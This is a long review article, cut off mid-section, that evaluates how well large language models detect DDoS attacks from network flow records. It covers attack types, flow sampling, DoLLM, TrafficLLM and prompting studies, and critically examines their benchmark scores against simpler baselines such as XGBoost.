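# Large language models for detecting DDoS attacks and analysing network traffic: what tests have shown and what remains unproven

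## DDoS attacks, traffic records and the ways a language model can read them

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack tries to make a website, server or whole network unreachable by flooding it, or the links that lead to it, with traffic from many machines at once. The machines usually belong to a botnet, a collection of hijacked computers, cameras and home routers that one operator controls remotely. Defenders have to separate the flood from ordinary traffic, and because most attacks end within minutes, they mostly have to automate this. Detection software has long relied on fixed thresholds, hand-written rules and fairly small statistical models. Since 2023 researchers have also tried large language models (LLMs), which are transformers pre-trained on text, usually with a billion or more parameters. Some researchers use the LLM to label traffic as attack or benign, while others use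 it to explain an alarm that simpler software has raised.

### Kinds of attack

In *Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA sorts attacks by what they exhaust, distinguishing attacks on bandwidth, network protocols and applications. It adds that attackers often combine these types. Each individual technique is called an attack vector.

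A volumetric flood overwhelms its target with the amount of traffic it sends. In a UDP flood, bots send packets over UDP, a protocol with no opening handshake, to ports on the target, which must check for each packet whether a program is listening on that port. A SYN flood needs less bandwidth. It exploits TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, which opens each connection with a three-step handshake. The bots repeatedly send the opening SYN packet without completing the handshake, until the server has no room left for half-open connections.

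In a reflection attack, the attacker uses other people's servers to send traffic to the victim. UDP does not verify the sender's address, so an attacker can send a small request to a public server with the victim's address forged as the source, and the server replies to the victim. If the reply is bigger than the request, the attack is also an amplification attack. The amplification factor is the number of payload bytes in the reply divided by the number in the request. CISA's *UDP-Based Amplification Attacks* lists factors of 28 to 54 for DNS (the system that translates domain names into addresses), 556.9 for NTP (a time protocol), and 10,000 to 51,000 for memcached (caching software). AWS's *UDP reflection attacks* gives an example at the upper DNS figure, where a 64-byte request sends more than 3,400 bytes to the victim. In a DNS flood, by contrast, bots send ordinary queries straight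 to the victim's own DNS servers until those servers can no longer respond to anyone. In traffic records, the amplification attack appears as large replies from legitimate servers, and the DNS flood appears as a mass of small queries.

Application-layer floods consist of requests that look valid individually, such as HTTP requests for a page that takes a lot of computation to generate. They can overload a server's processor while leaving much of the link's capacity unused. Encryption hides the requests from anyone monitoring the network between client and server, and a summary of the traffic may look much like one from a period of heavy legitimate use.

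Carpet bombing spreads an attack over many addresses in a network, so that the shared link fills up although no single address appears to be under attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DoLLM*, which presents an LLM-based detector of the same name, analysed 26 minutes of packets from an attack in August 2022 that lasted more than seven hours. In each minute they examined, over 200 machines were sending to over 100 addresses. The attack used more than five vectors, and 80% of its flows carried less than 9.65 bytes per second. They also cite a figure that 73.19% of carpet-bombing attacks are too weak at each address to trigger a per-address threshold. The paper gives the same percentage for the benign packets that a rival defence dropped in a test, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

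Estimates of how common carpet bombing is vary, even between reports from the same company. *Attacks on Demand* (2026), a report by NETSCOUT, which sells DDoS defences to network operators, put it at 4.54% of the attacks the company observed in the first half of 2026, up from 3.97% a year earlier. NETSCOUT's previous report, *Unmasking the Swarm* (2026), gave daily averages for the second half of 2025 that rose from about 750 to about 830. That is less than 2% of the roughly 44,000 total attacks a day, so the company has presumably counted in more than one way. Vercara (2026), which also sells DDoS protection, classed 16.3% of the 2,681 attacks it handled in February 2026 as carpet bombing.

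### How many attacks, and how long they last

Cloudflare (2026), whose network sits in front of more than a fifth of the web, stopped 18.2 million network-layer attacks between July and September 2026, 208% more than in the same quarter of 2025. It also blocked 14.4 trillion HTTP requests that it attributed to DDoS attacks. Of the network-layer attacks, 98% were small, at under 1 gigabit per second. The number above 1 terabit per second fell from 805 in the previous quarter to 251, and Cloudflare tentatively links the drop to police action against four large botnets.

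Attack totals from different companies are hard to compare. NETSCOUT counted 9.1 million attacks in the first half of 2026, while Cloudflare (2026) counted 23.2 million. The two companies monitor different networks, and a burst of traffic against several addresses can count as one attack or many, depending on the counting rule.

Even a small attack of 100 megabits per second is enough to overwhelm a server or website, according to Cloudflare. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* that firewalls and load balancers can run out of resources while bandwidth remains. Attacks of billions of packets per second have also overwhelmed the line cards inside routers, cutting off customers who were not the targets. A detector that measures only bandwidth will miss some of these attacks.

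The companies agree that attacks are getting shorter, but their figures differ. Cloudflare reports that 96% of network-layer attacks in the third quarter ended in under ten minutes, up from 90.6% in the first half of the year, and that some record-size attacks lasted 35 seconds. Vercara's median attack in February lasted 8.58 minutes, but a few long ones raised the mean to 21.25 minutes. Attacks of a minute or less are still rare in NETSCOUT's data, though their share rose from 1.6% to 3.1% in half a year.

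Nokia's *DDoS in 2025* reports that 37% of attacks ended within two minutes and 78% within five. It concludes that a defence slower than one minute will miss most attacks entirely, but this overstates Nokia's own figures, since 63% of the attacks were still running after two minutes. All these companies sell automatic protection and have a commercial interest in saying that defences must be fast. Still, attacks this short leave no time for a person to read each alert before any response begins, and they give a detector a minute or two at best. Slower tools could have some use against the longest attacks. The longest one by a Mirai-type botnet that Cloudflare saw in the quarter lasted 49.7 hours.

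### One packet on its way to the scrubber

When a packet from a DNS amplification attack enters an internet provider's network, the router forwards it and adds it to the interface counters, which are running totals of the packets and bytes that have crossed each port. These counters are always on and use few router resources. They show that a link is filling, but not whose traffic is filling it.

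Operators use flow records to summarise traffic. A flow is all the packets that share source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol within a time window. *Cisco Systems NetFlow Services Export V9* (Claise, 2004), which specifies a widely used export format, treats a flow as one-directional, so a request and its reply make two flows. The router keeps a table of current flows. For each packet, it adds one to the flow's packet count and the packet's length to the byte count, or starts a new entry if the flow is not yet in the table (Auvik, *What is NetFlow?*). The finished record holds addresses, ports, counts and timestamps, but not the packets' contents.

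The router sends a record to a collector when the flow has carried no traffic for a short time, typically 15 seconds, or has been active for a set time. Zenarmor's *What is NetFlow* gives default active limits of up to 30 minutes. At that setting, a steady flood inside one flow could begin and end before the router sent any record of it, so detecting DDoS attacks requires a shorter limit. The deployment that Li and colleagues designed for a large national internet provider sends reports every minute.

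Busy routers also sample traffic. In the same design, the router examines one packet in 4,000. If it picks packets at random, a flow of *n* packets has a 1 − (1 − 1/4000)^*n* chance of being recorded, which is about 0.25% for ten packets and about 63% for 4,000. A big flood still shows up clearly because it sends so many packets. Carpet bombing is harder to see. At 9.65 bytes per second, a flow sends some 579 bytes a minute, perhaps a dozen small packets, and has about a 0.3% chance of being recorded in that minute. The collector receives scattered flows with one recorded packet each. *Flow Monitoring Explained*, by Hofstede, Čeleda and colleagues, describes observation, export, collection and analysis as closely dependent on one another. A detector that analyses these flow records, with or without an LLM, cannot recover what the sampling left out.

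If the router sampled the packet and the detector flags its flow, the operator announces a new route over BGP, the protocol by which networks tell each other where to send traffic. The new route diverts the victim's traffic through scrubbing equipment, which inspects individual packets, drops those it classifies as part of the attack and returns the rest to the link. The amount of traffic diverted depends on how precise the alarm was. Li and colleagues note that operators who cannot single out the attack flows in a carpet-bombing attack may divert whole network segments, which delays innocent users and loads the scrubbers with clean traffic.

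Pogorelec reports from NETSCOUT's data that service providers applied mitigation to only 23.12% of observed attacks in the first half of 2026, often prioritising their own shared infrastructure.

Another kind of record, the packet capture, stores the packets themselves, including any unencrypted contents. Fast links carry too much traffic to store in full, so operators capture packets only briefly, during a suspicious period or at the scrubber.

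### Detectors without a language model

The simplest detector is a threshold, which raises an alarm when an address receives more than a set number of packets per second. CISA advises organisations to measure normal traffic first, since a threshold is not very useful without a baseline. More specific rules use some knowledge of particular attack vectors. For reflection attacks, CISA suggests alerts on large UDP packets sent to high-numbered ports and on UDP packets that are not part of an exchange the protected network started.

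Statistical detectors measure how traffic is distributed, often by its entropy, which is high when traffic spreads evenly over many addresses and falls when it converges on one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Holmes* and see two lasting weaknesses for cloud networks: somebody has to tune the thresholds, and an alarm comes with little evidence that an engineer could check afterwards.

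The usual machine-learning method for flow data is a tree ensemble. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on a flow's features (is the source port 53? is the average packet longer than 1,000 bytes?) that ends in a score. XGBoost builds many such trees one after another, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their scores. It trains quickly, runs on an ordinary processor, and is the natural baseline for methods that need more computation.

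Li and colleagues object that such models classify each flow by its own features, while the flows in a carpet-bombing attack look benign individually and are recognisable as an attack when viewed as a group. In the attack they studied, 80% of pairs of attack flows had a similarity above 0.95, where the maximum is 1, and benign flows resembled each other much less. The observation is sound, but an LLM is not the only possible remedy, because an engineer can also give XGBoost features that describe the group, such as the number of similar flows into the same subnet in the past minute.

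### Transformers, briefly

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. A long number usually breaks into several tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 4,096 numbers in the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open LLM that Meta released in 2023. In every layer, self-attention computes for each pair of tokens how much one should influence the other, then uses these weights to replace each embedding with a mixture of information from the whole sequence. After dozens of layers, each token's embedding depends on everything around it. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sequence's length, which is one reason long inputs take a lot of computation.

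Developers pre-train an LLM by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusting its weights, the model's internal numbers, to reduce the error. During this training, a causal mask stops each token from drawing on later ones, so the model cannot see the token it has to predict. The mask suits text generation, but when a model labels a batch of flows that have all arrived already, it prevents the model from using later flows to interpret earlier ones, and some researchers remove it.

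### Four ways to connect an LLM to traffic

Some methods, such as DoLLM, use an LLM to analyse traffic without giving it any text. Researchers describe each flow by a few numbers, such as its byte count, packet count and average packet length, and train a small network to convert those numbers into an embedding of the size that the LLM expects. The LLM then processes a sequence of flows as if each were a word, and a small added layer turns each output embedding into a probability of attack. The LLM is frozen, meaning that its pre-trained weights don't change, and only the added parts learn. This approach assumes that self-attention trained on language can also pick up relations between flows. It doesn't use the model's knowledge of what a SYN flood is, because the input and output contain no words.

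To fine-tune a model on flow text, the researcher writes each record out in words, such as "protocol UDP, source port 53, 40 packets, 56,000 bytes", and trains the model further on many such lines with their correct labels. Full fine-tuning of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so most people use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA trains two thin matrices whose product is the correction. If these are 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, they hold 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% of the original. The result is a classifier for the kinds of traffic in the training data, which may not have learnt anything about attacks in general.

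Prompting involves no training. The user gives a general-purpose model the flow record and the question as text, either alone (zero-shot) or with a few labelled examples (few-shot). Anyone with access to a model can do this in an afternoon, which helps to explain its popularity. But unless the prompt describes the network's normal traffic, the model has no basis for classifying 40 packets from port 53 as routine or alarming on that network.

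An LLM agent can use tools and starts work after other software has detected something unusual. Holmes, a system built by Chen and colleagues, monitors interface counters continuously. When they cross a limit, it quickly checks sampled packets to identify the main protocol and the probable victim. It then extracts a limited amount of evidence from a packet capture and gives it to the LLM as text. The LLM must return its verdict in a fixed format with exact quotations from that evidence, and it may answer that the attack type is unknown.

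Chen and colleagues give three reasons for this role: an engineer can't tell from a classifier's score how it was reached, classifiers can be confidently wrong about traffic unlike their training data, and cloud companies seldom have labelled attacks to train on. They concede that an LLM can also misread its tools' output, for example by mistaking harmless TCP retransmissions for a flood. Improving the LLM would not help with attacks that leave the counters below their trigger, because those attacks never reach the model.

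Papers often discuss LLMs alongside traffic encoders such as ET-BERT. Both are pre-trained transformers, but researchers train traffic encoders on network traffic instead of text such as manuals and incident reports. Traffic encoders are also usually much smaller than LLMs and cannot follow written instructions. A good or bad result for one kind of model is therefore weak evidence about the other.

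### How studies keep score

Suppose a detector labels 1,000 flows, of which 100 belong to an attack.

| | Labelled attack | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Attack flows (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Benign flows (900) | 45 | 855 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 90 of 135, or 0.67. Recall is the share of attack flows caught, here 90 of 100, or 0.90. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.77. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so high recall alone does not give a detector a high F1. The false positive rate is the share of benign flows wrongly labelled as attacks, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of benign flows passed, (0.90 + 0.95) ÷ 2, or 0.925.

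Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 94.5%, but a program that calls everything benign would reach 90% on the same flows without catching a single attack. That program's balanced accuracy is 0.5, the level of chance. The calculation of F1 leaves out the 855 benign flows that were correctly passed. Precision drops when attacks are rarer, even if the detector behaves as before.

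The number of false alarms implied by a false positive rate also depends on what a study counts. A rate of 5% on one-minute windows of traffic means about 72 false alarms a day. If a network records a million benign flows a minute, the same rate on individual flows means 50,000 false alarms every minute.

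## Benchmark tests of models trained to label flows

To teach an LLM to label traffic, researchers usually train it on part of a public data set of labelled flows and test it on the rest. DoLLM, the carpet-bombing detector by Li and colleagues, is a good example because it targets DDoS attacks specifically and because its reported gain of up to 33.3% depends on details that are easy to miss.

### How DoLLM turns flows into a sequence

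An LLM is sensitive to the position of each token, but flows, unlike words in a text, reach a collector in no meaningful order. DoLLM therefore sorts each batch by average packet length, breaking ties by number of packets, protocol, source port and destination port. It then fills a fixed number of bins from the sorted list as evenly as possible. If the flows don't divide evenly, the remainder is spread over the first bins, one extra flow each.

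With ten flows and four bins, *q* = 2 and *r* = 2, so the bins hold 3, 3, 2 and 2 flows. DoLLM repeats the last flow in each shorter bin to fill the gap, then takes one flow from each bin to form a sequence. Numbering the sorted flows from 1 to 10 gives three sequences of four:

| | Sequence 1 | Sequence 2 | Sequence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bin 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Bin 3 | 7 | 8 | 8 (repeat) |
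| Bin 4 | 9 | 10 | 10 (repeat) |

The real system has 64 bins, so each sequence contains 64 flows, and a given position always holds roughly the same kind of flow. This method produces only 375 sequences from 24,000 flows, which is too few for training, so Li and colleagues also drew flows at random from each bin until they had 15,000 sequences.

DoLLM describes each flow with nine features: source port, destination port, protocol, total bytes, total packets, and the mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation of packet length. It leaves out IP addresses because attackers can forge the source and carpet bombing has no fixed target. It scales the six numerical features to between 0 and 1, and replaces each port or protocol with the share of flows that have the same value. For example, if 30% of flows have source port 53, the source port feature for those flows is 0.3.

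A small two-layer network turns the nine numbers into an embedding for the frozen Llama 2. The model runs without its causal mask, so each flow's output can depend on all 63 other flows in its sequence. Two added layers reduce each output from 4,096 numbers to 256 and then to a probability of attack.

During training, the loss for a sequence of *N* flows is

L = −(1/*N*) Σ [*yᵢ* log *ŷᵢ* + (1 − *yᵢ*) log(1 − *ŷᵢ*)]

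where *yᵢ* is 1 for an attack flow and 0 for a benign one, and *ŷᵢ* is the predicted probability of attack. An attack flow that the model rates at 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one that it rates at 0.1 adds 2.30. The added layers that learn from this loss are not negligible: the step from 4,096 numbers to 256 alone has about a million weights.

### Scores on simulated carpet bombing

CIC-DDoS2019 is a public data set with 11 types of DDoS attack. Each attack targets a single victim, and the data set has few benign flows. Li and colleagues therefore built a carpet-bombing data set by combining its attack flows with benign flows from MAWI, an archive of traffic from a backbone network. They then spread the destinations over 2,560 addresses and gave every flow a random timestamp.

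The researchers compared DoLLM with XGBoost, a small neural network and a support vector machine (an older method that fits a boundary between two classes). All four methods received the same nine features. In the first test, attack and benign flows were equally common and the training data included every attack vector. In the other two tests, the researchers trained the models on DNS, NTP and SYN floods, then tested them on more floods of those types in one and on the eight remaining vectors in the other. The table gives F1 scores.

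| Method | All vectors in training | Same three vectors | Eight unfamiliar vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoLLM | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.964 |
| Small neural network | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.916 |
| Support vector machine | 0.939 | 0.914 | 0.913 |
| XGBoost | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.723 |

In the first test, DoLLM was only slightly more accurate than the small neural network (0.982 against 0.979), a difference of about 24 flows in a test set of about 8,000. Li and colleagues give one figure per method and don't report how much results varied over repeated runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

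The models also differ in their false alarm rates, which F1 scores don't show separately. When attack and benign flows are equally common, the false positive rate is recall × (1/precision − 1). This gives about 1.7% for DoLLM, 3.5% for the small neural network and 1.4% for XGBoost. XGBoost raised the fewest false alarms but missed the most attack flows, 4.9% compared with DoLLM's 1.8%.

The advertised 33.3% gain comes from the last column, which compares DoLLM's 0.964 with 0.723 for XGBoost, the weakest method in that test. DoLLM's gain over the next best method, the small neural network, is 5.2%. Li and colleagues also write that DoLLM declined least on unfamiliar vectors, but the support vector machine's F1 fell by only 0.001 and its accuracy rose. *Large Language Models powered Network Attack Detection* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, describes the same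 design but gives the gain on unfamiliar vectors as up to 24%, without explaining the change.

Li and colleagues also tested DoLLM on 2,000 attack flows among 20,000 benign ones, a more realistic mixture than before, although one flow in eleven was still an attack. DoLLM's lead was larger in this test, with an F1 6.6% higher than the other methods' and recall at least 17.4% higher.

DoLLM could have trouble with much rarer attacks, because its binning puts the most similar flows into different sequences. This does no harm when half the batch is attack traffic, because a sequence of 64 flows then contains about 32 attack flows. If only 1% of the batch were attack flows, a sequence would contain fewer than one on average, leaving no group for self-attention to detect.

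### Other explanations for DoLLM's lead

Every attack flow in these tests came from one network and every benign flow from another, so a model could score well by telling the networks apart. Different software may also have computed the features for each dataset, because CIC-DDoS2019 supplies its own flow statistics, while Li and colleagues calculated the MAWI statistics themselves. If one program counted packet headers in the packet length and the other did not, that difference alone would separate many attack flows from benign ones.

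The test on unfamiliar attack vectors has the same problem, because its training and test data came from the same two networks. All four methods could have used the same clue, so the problem casts more doubt on their high scores than on their ranking. One way to check would be to count how many of the few benign flows in CIC-DDoS2019 the trained model labels as attacks, but Li and colleagues do not report doing this.

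Li and colleagues also used the timestamps they had assigned at random to divide the flows into training and test portions. Dividing flows by time normally keeps one burst of an attack from landing in both portions, but here the division was effectively random, so near-identical flows from one attack tool probably ended up in both. This affects only the tests on familiar vectors.

XGBoost's collapse may be partly due to how DoLLM's features encode ports. With three vectors in training, many attack flows use the same port, so that port's share is high. With eight vectors, each port's share is probably lower, so a tree that had learnt a cut-off for that share would miss attacks. This is only a guess, and the small neural network's performance fell much less with the same inputs.

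DoLLM also had more information than the other models. It classified each flow alongside 63 others, while they classified each flow alone, with only the port and protocol shares as information about other traffic. In an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to measure its contribution, Li and colleagues replaced the sorted sequences with windows of 64 flows in order of arrival. F1 on unfamiliar vectors fell by 5.6%, to about 0.91, which suggests that the arrangement of the flows matters a great deal. The small neural network scored 0.916 on the same test. Without sorting, a frozen seven-billion-parameter LLM with 64 flows therefore did no better than a small network with one, so DoLLM's lead depended on the sorting. Group features, such as each flow's rank in the sorted batch, might have helped the other models as much.

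In a second ablation, Li and colleagues varied the number of Llama layers. The model was nearly as accurate with 16 layers as with all 32, and Li and colleagues suggest that a few may be enough. They did not test Llama with random weights, or a small transformer trained from scratch on the same sorted sequences. The results reasonably support sorting flows and analysing them in groups, but they do not show whether this requires a model pre-trained on text.

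### Small LLMs against decision trees

Other researchers write flows out as text and fine-tune the LLM itself. Mehavilla, Rodríguez and colleagues ran one of the more careful comparisons in *Evaluating large language models effectiveness for flow-based intrusion detection* (2025). They used CIC IoT 2023, a data set of traffic from 105 smart-home and similar devices, and kept four classes: benign traffic, DDoS floods, floods from the Mirai botnet, and scanning. They removed addresses, ports and timestamps so the models could not memorise particular machines.

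The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Llama 3.2 1B. The first two have about 120 million parameters each, well below the usual size of an LLM. The researchers also trained GPT-2 and GPT-Neo from random weights, and pre-trained both on years of unlabelled traffic logs before fine-tuning. Each training set had either 10,000 or 50,000 flows per class. The table gives some of the F1 scores.

| Model | Attack or benign, 10,000 | Attack or benign, 50,000 | Four classes, 10,000 | Four classes, 50,000 |
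|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.970 |
| Random forest | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.954 | 0.956 |
| GPT-2, text | 0.962 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.956 |
| GPT-2, random weights | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| GPT-2, traffic logs | 0.964 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.961 |
| GPT-Neo, text | 0.965 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| GPT-Neo, random weights | 0.947 | 0.959 | 0.934 | 0.954 |
| GPT-Neo, traffic logs | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.948 | 0.960 |
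| Llama 3.2 1B, text | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.942 | 0.945 |

XGBoost has the highest score in every column, but its F1 of 0.9696 for four classes and 50,000 flows must be wrong. An F1 averaged over classes cannot exceed the midpoint of average precision and average recall, which is 0.9675 in this test. The published figure is identical to the score in the attack-or-benign test, so it is probably a copying error. The true figure is likely to be about 0.967, which would still be the highest. Llama's 0.946 in the first column has the same problem.

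Mehavilla and colleagues' results offer little support for their conclusion that LLMs suit cases where labelled data is limited. With fewer labels, XGBoost's lead in the attack-or-benign test shrinks from 0.006 to 0.002 but does not disappear, and the smaller training set still has 10,000 labelled flows per class, which is not a shortage. They also ran each model only once, and GPT-2's four-class score fell when it had five times as much training data, so differences of a few thousandths may be due to chance. With 10,000 flows per class, GPT-Neo wrongly flagged 2.6% of benign flows and missed 3.8% of malicious ones, compared with 1.7% and 3.3% for XGBoost.

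Two studies that used far fewer labels give mixed results. *Lightweight LLMs for Network Attack Detection in IoT Networks* (Sudasinghe, Liyanage and Pussewalage, 2026) used 400 training flows for each of 24 classes from the same data set. The best LLM, again Llama 3.2 1B, reached an F1 of 0.712, while a random forest, which combines the votes of many independently trained decision trees, reached 0.716. The number of test flows the two classified correctly differed by about 13 out of 2,400. Larger LLMs had lower F1 scores, with 0.699 for Mistral 7B and 0.679 for an eight-billion-parameter Llama.

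Ali, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unknown Attack Detection in IoT Networks Using Pretrained Language Models*, trained models on as few as 100 flows per class and averaged the scores over ten runs. They used BERT models, which are transformers pre-trained on text and much smaller than current LLMs. On 24 classes from CIC IoT 2023, the random forest had an F1 of 0.729, against 0.658 for the best BERT model. On six classes from IoT-23, the best BERT model scored higher, with 0.590 against 0.554.

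With up to 100,000 flows per class, BERT models led on both data sets (0.822 to 0.801 and 0.651 to 0.621), though each result came from a single run. On CIC IoT 2023, the text-pre-trained models therefore needed more labels to overtake the tree-based models. If their main benefit were learning from few examples, one would expect the opposite. Ali and colleagues did not include XGBoost in this comparison.

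Averages over many classes are a poor measure of DDoS detection, but Sudasinghe and colleagues also give scores for each class. Their Llama model was perfect on ICMP floods and on two kinds of TCP flood with unusual flags, but its F1 was only 0.38 on distributed SYN floods and 0.72 on distributed UDP floods. Some of these mistakes would matter little to an operator. The data set separately labels SYN floods from one machine and from many, and a single flow cannot show how many machines took part.

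More seriously, the model labelled 52 of the 100 benign test flows as attacks. The small, balanced training set may partly explain this, but a detector with that false positive rate would be unusable on a live network.

### Newer DDoS studies and retrieval

Few studies have fine-tuned an LLM specifically on DDoS traffic, and their comparisons are often weak. In their review of earlier work, Mehavilla and colleagues describe a 2024 study that fine-tuned Llama 2 on attacks from the CIC-IDS-2017 data set and reported scores above 98%. The study compared the model only with other neural networks and did not specify how it selected features. Six of the nine LLM studies in their summary gave the model addresses, ports or timestamps. A model can use these to identify the attacking machines in a data set without learning anything general about attacks.

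Some newer systems use retrieval, in which software looks up labelled flows similar to the new one and adds them to the LLM's prompt. Sudasinghe and colleagues tested this on ten attack types that they had left out of fine-tuning. Overall accuracy was 42.6%, but F1 was 0.95 for both HTTP floods and Slowloris, an attack that ties up a server by keeping many connections open.

They describe this as zero-shot detection, although the retrieval store contained about 700 labelled flows of each supposedly unseen type. At least one of the three most similar stored flows had the right label 97% of the time for one DDoS attack and 99% for the other. Copying the label of the nearest flow might have worked about as well as their method, but they do not report that comparison.

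*Intelligent Detection and Mitigation of Carpet-Bombing DDoS Attacks in SDN* (2026) also combines retrieval with an LLM, in a software-defined network, where a central controller directs the switches. Its system reached an F1 of 0.9992 using the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and flows described in words. The other LLMs tested were also highly accurate, so the choice of model seems to have mattered little. The test traffic may have been easy to classify, or the retrieved examples may account for most of the accuracy.

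### TrafficLLM's two-stage tuning

In *TrafficLLM*, Cui, Lin and colleagues (2025) set out to build one system for many kinds of traffic analysis. They wrote packet fields as text, giving each field's name and value, such as a source port of 443, and masked addresses and ports. A tokenizer trained on traffic kept field names whole, which cut the average packet from 1,445 tokens to 699. They used Llama 2 7B and ChatGLM2 6B, both open LLMs, for most experiments.

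In the first stage of tuning, the model learns from about 9,200 written instructions to identify the task a user wants. In the second, it learns to match traffic to labels, using a separate small set of added parameters for each task. The original LLM stays frozen in both stages. When an analyst asks whether traffic comes from a botnet, the system uses the first set of parameters to identify the task, then loads the set for botnets. To add a task, the developer trains another set without changing the rest.

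Cui and colleagues report that Llama 2 averaged 10.2% accuracy across three tasks when trained in a single stage and 95.0% when trained in two. Two of the tasks had 20 possible labels and the third had two, so guessing at random among each task's own labels would average 20%. The single-stage model scored below that, probably because it was giving labels from the wrong task or text that wasn't a label. That is a real failure, but using a separate classifier for each task would also avoid it.

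Across ten data sets, TrafficLLM's F1 ranged from 0.932 to 0.996. The paper's abstract reports 0.9875 for traffic detection, and the text calls this an average, but the ten published scores average about 0.971. ET-BERT, a traffic encoder, averaged about 0.927 and tied with TrafficLLM at 0.981 on Tor traffic. The comparison also included other neural networks and older methods based on traffic statistics, but not XGBoost on flow features. The data sets cover malware, botnets, web attacks, VPN use and similar subjects, but none is a collection of DDoS floods. Cui and colleagues' results are therefore some evidence that an LLM can learn to label packets written as text, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it can distinguish a DDoS flood from heavy legitimate traffic.

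### Does pre-training on text contribute anything?

The most direct evidence comes from Mehavilla and colleagues, whose tests found that GPT-2 and GPT-Neo did better with weights pre-trained on text than with random ones in all eight comparisons, by 0.001 to 0.025 in F1. For both models and both tasks, the gain was larger with 10,000 flows per class than with 50,000. A pattern this consistent is unlikely to be chance alone, even with single runs. But each model trained for at most ten epochs (passes through the data), which may have been too few for the random-weight models to finish learning. XGBoost still did better with no pre-training, so pre-training may only have reduced a disadvantage of using transformers for this kind of data.

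The benefit probably did not come from knowing what the traffic fields mean. Mehavilla and colleagues gave the LLMs rows of values without field names, and scores fell by about one percentage point when they added the names in a structured format. Ali and colleagues also left out the names. With large training sets, their two BERT models pre-trained on cybersecurity text did no better than ordinary BERT on CIC IoT 2023, though both were slightly ahead on IoT-23. By contrast, *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) gives its language model the field names, and treats them as a leading possible explanation for why the model's performance stayed stable on disguised traffic.

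*HFL-FlowLLM* (2025) replaced the LLM's usual word-by-word output with a simple classification layer, which made the labels for malware traffic more accurate.

Cui and colleagues tested whether pre-training helps TrafficLLM by replacing its base model's weights with random ones. Performance dropped dramatically on mobile-app traffic and multi-stage intrusions. However, their usual method freezes the LLM and trains only a small set of added parameters. If they did the same here, the added parameters had to work with billions of random weights that training could not change. The result would then show only that TrafficLLM's method needs a pre-trained model, and a smaller transformer trained fully on traffic might still do well.

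LLM-based forecasters of time series, such as electricity demand, are a closer parallel to DoLLM because they also feed numbers into an LLM through added layers. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) removed the LLM from three popular forecasters or replaced it with a basic attention layer. Forecasts did not get worse, and in most cases they improved. The pre-trained LLMs did no better than models trained from scratch, even with few training examples.

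Later work is more favourable to pre-training. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) found that a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model pre-trained on text learnt forecasting faster than the same model starting from random weights. The paper attributes this to a general way of representing sequences, which the model learns from text and can reuse on other data. The same could apply to flows, though DoLLM has to sort them to put them in a sequence.

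Pre-training on unsuitable data may not help. *Improving DNS Exfiltration Detection via Transformer Pretraining* (2026) studied a transformer that detects stolen data hidden in DNS queries. Pre-training on closely matched DNS data improved detection at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Pre-training on a different DNS dataset gave worse results than starting from random weights at first, and about equal results after more training. Ordinary text presumably differs more from flow records than one set of DNS queries does from another, but LLMs train on much broader tasks than this model did, so the result may not apply to them.

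*Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) shows why a high score from a frozen model like DoLLM is not enough to establish that pre-training helped. The frozen models in that study produced representations that a classifier could use even with random weights, perhaps partly because the surrounding steps for preparing and combining the data are useful in themselves. The study concludes that researchers should measure the value of pre-trained weights by comparing them with random weights in the same architecture. For DoLLM, this would mean changing only Llama's weights and keeping the sorting, the added layers and the 64-flow sequences.

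## Tests of general-purpose models that are only prompted

Almost all the models in the previous section learnt from labelled traffic, whereas a prompted model relies only on its pre-training and the contents of the prompt. Prompting would suit operators with no recorded attacks to train on, and it directly tests whether an LLM's general knowledge of networks helps it to detect attacks. Most published results are poor, often because the model flags far too much benign traffic. The one system with near-perfect scores looks up labelled examples in a store of 80,000 records, and its tests don't show that it needs the LLM.

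### One flow as a prompt

A zero-shot prompt for a single flow might look like this:

> The line below describes one network flow, with features separated by "|". Decide whether the flow is benign or part of a DDoS attack. Give your reasons first, then write the label on a line of its own.
>
> Protocol: TCP | Destination port: 80 | Duration: 3.0 s | Packets sent: 3 | Packets received: 0 | Average packet length: 60 bytes

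This flow could come from a bot in a SYN flood or from a customer's laptop that tried three times to reach a web server that was down. No model can distinguish the two from this one line, because the difference is how many other machines are doing the same thing, and the prompt doesn't include that.

Accuracy also depends on how the prompt presents the data. In *Application of Large Language Models to DDoS Attack Detection* (2023), Guastalla, Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 ten labelled examples of traffic from city sensors. Accuracy was about 70% when the prompt included a description of what each number meant, and 50–55%, close to guessing, when it didn't. The fine-tuned models that Mehavilla and colleagues tested, however, did slightly better without field names. The two results are compatible because a model can learn what each number means during fine-tuning, whereas a model that is only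 prompted needs that information in the prompt.

### Early tests with GPT models

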